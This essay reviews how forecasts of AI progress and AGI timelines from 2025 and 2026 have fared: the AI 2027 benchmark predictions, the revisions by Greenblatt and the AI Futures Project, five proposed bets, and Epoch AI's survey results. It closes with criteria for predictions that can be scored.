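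Graders can disagree about a prediction even when it gives a number and a date. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a best score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave the same model 80% and called the forecast "remarkably close". AI had made 19% of the predicted gain by the first figure and 62% by the second. The higher score probably came from a more generous test set-up, and the prediction didn't specify which set-up to use.

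Coding and research uplift got the worst grade, at 17% of the predicted pace, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Uplift had since risen about as steeply as they expected, but from that lower starting point.

By August 2026 the group's estimate of the overall pace had risen to 70–90%. They had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, which may explain part of the rise.

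Three of the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 now point in different directions:

- **Uplift:** The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.8 times by October. The two measures aren't identical, but the prediction with the worst grade in February now looks close to schedule.
- **Revenue:** The leading company was to reach $55 billion a year. Anthropic was already at $47 billion in May, according to Wiblin, and growing very fast.
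- **Time horizon:** A central run of the group's original model had AI completing 80% of tasks that take a person three working weeks. Recent models manage about one week, probably at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is one working day, nearly four doublings short. That is more than a year behind.

This method is also limited because *AI 2027* differs most from slower forecasts in what happens during 2027, so matching its story of 2025 is weak evidence for the rest. Some of its statements were already true when the group published them, such as the description of companies training models to follow a written specification. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected it to be hard to be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether AI would take off in 2027.

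### Forecasters who reversed direction

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. In August, after GPT-5 came out, he lowered it to about 15%. AI had improved somewhat faster than its historical rate, but he had thought a much bigger jump was possible. He calculated that time horizons would have to double every 96 days for AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, but he expected them to double about every 170 days.

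In spring 2026 he raised the chance to just under 30%, in his article for Redwood Research on easily checked software tasks. Two generations of models had beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to scale up training substantially that year. He had also tested AI on two very large software projects, where it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He said he had been wrong to expect AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, when it was around 20 times as long.

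Greenblatt treated the evidence from early 2025 as about 1.9 to 1 against early automation, and the later evidence as about 2.3 to 1 in favour. Neither was strong, and together they left him close to his original estimate.

The time-horizon trend explains only part of Greenblatt's second change. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's spring update calculated that, if horizons doubled every 125 days, AI would reach month-long tasks only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had forecast in August. By contrast, his median forecast for full automation had moved by about two years.

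The AI Futures Project's forecasters also lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. The 2025 change came largely from correcting their own model. In April 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved about a year and a half earlier. They had cut their estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt was also impressed by Opus 4.6 and cited METR's time-horizon trend, so his revision and theirs shouldn't count as independent evidence for short timelines.

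Metaculus users' date for "weakly general AI" became later between August 2025 and July 2026, while their median date for the first general AI system became about eight months earlier. A crowd's median has no agreed explanation, so it is hard to learn from this difference.

GPT-5 may have been a poor test. Wiblin says it was on the existing trend, although the public saw it as a flop. A reader of Greenblatt's August post suggested that OpenAI had wanted a small, cheap model more than an impressive one. But Greenblatt was right to treat an ordinary result as some evidence against very short timelines, because he had previously thought an extraordinary one was likely if timelines were very short.

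### Five bets on the disagreement

*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* (2025) tried to turn the whole debate into bets, none of which has fully resolved.

| Bet | Deadline | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue and large companies' AI capital spending both double in a year | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Revenue has doubled, spending probably hasn't |
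| The fastest training runs take a quarter as long as equally large ones 18 months earlier, without much finer chips | Mid-2027 | Open |
| AI revenue per H100 chip passes $100,000 a year, up from about $10,000 | End of 2027 | Open, with no recent public estimate |
| Income per person in a G7 country grows 6% a year for three years before general-purpose robots are common | None | Open until at least 2029 |
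| One of the top three AI companies delays a frontier model by six months or more for safety | January 2028 | Open |

The first bet will be settled before the others. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% from a year earlier. Capital spending rose by only 84%. If the next quarter looks similar, the bet will fail as worded, even though the hardware boom it was meant to detect is clearly under way.

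The second bet was meant to show whether AI-written software can speed up progress without more hardware. But as one reader objected, a company could cut training time by three quarters just by using more chips at once, so the bet might succeed without any improvement in software.

The last bet shows how hard it is to foresee every case. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety and released its successor within weeks. A literal reader could say the cancelled model is delayed forever, while someone interested in the pace of AI would say the delay was short.

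Another problem is that the post's rules for combining the bets can contradict each other. It says that optimistic answers to three questions put AGI in 2026–2029, and that pessimistic answers to any two put it past 2040. Someone with three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones would have to believe both.

The post argued in passing that AI's high scores in mathematics meant little because AI hadn't produced a single new result. This went out of date before any of the bets came due, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Original mathematics was a useful indicator, but the post didn't make it one of the five.

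### How well people forecast a single year

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
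|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

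People who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark scores therefore gave almost no evidence about which group was right about timelines.

Respondents overestimated public concern more than threefold, but Epoch AI was more struck by how far they underestimated revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, which surprised a group that was unusually optimistic about AI progress.

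More cautious forecasters have predicted benchmark results less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute and Todd both found that experts underestimated recent gains. Epoch AI also cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biological work. A forecaster with this record shouldn't treat a surprisingly high score as strong evidence for short timelines, because some of the surprise comes from her habit of guessing too low.

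### What made a prediction possible to score

A prediction can be worded so loosely that almost no result would clearly refute it. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year as mostly false, but warns that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. Another forecaster made a prediction that was easier to grade, giving a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and none did.

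The predictions that were easiest to score had a threshold, a date, a source for the data, and a statement of what either outcome would mean. Most of the predictions above lack at least one of these.

| Prediction | Threshold | Date | Source | Meaning of each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman on robustness | None | 2026 | None | Fast path if it improves, slow path if it doesn't |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified | 85% | Mid-2025 | Public scores, but no stated test conditions | Stretch or shrink the scenario |
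| Bet on Nvidia and capital spending | Both double | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Company accounts | Clear unless only one doubles |
| Bet on revenue per chip | $100,000 | End of 2027 | No regular public figure | None for results in the middle, such as $40,000 |
| Bet on growth in a G7 country | 6% a year for three years | None | National statistics | Stated only if it happens |

People who grade predictions can also state in advance what would change their verdicts. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the grading standards later.

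A prediction can be easy to score without being informative. Anyone can look up whether a G7 country's economy has grown 6% a year for three years, but by then we would probably already know when AGI would arrive. The speed-up of AI research was highly informative, but Newman had no public source for it in January 2025. He could still have listed it with a threshold and a date, and noted that an outside body would need access to a company's records to check it.
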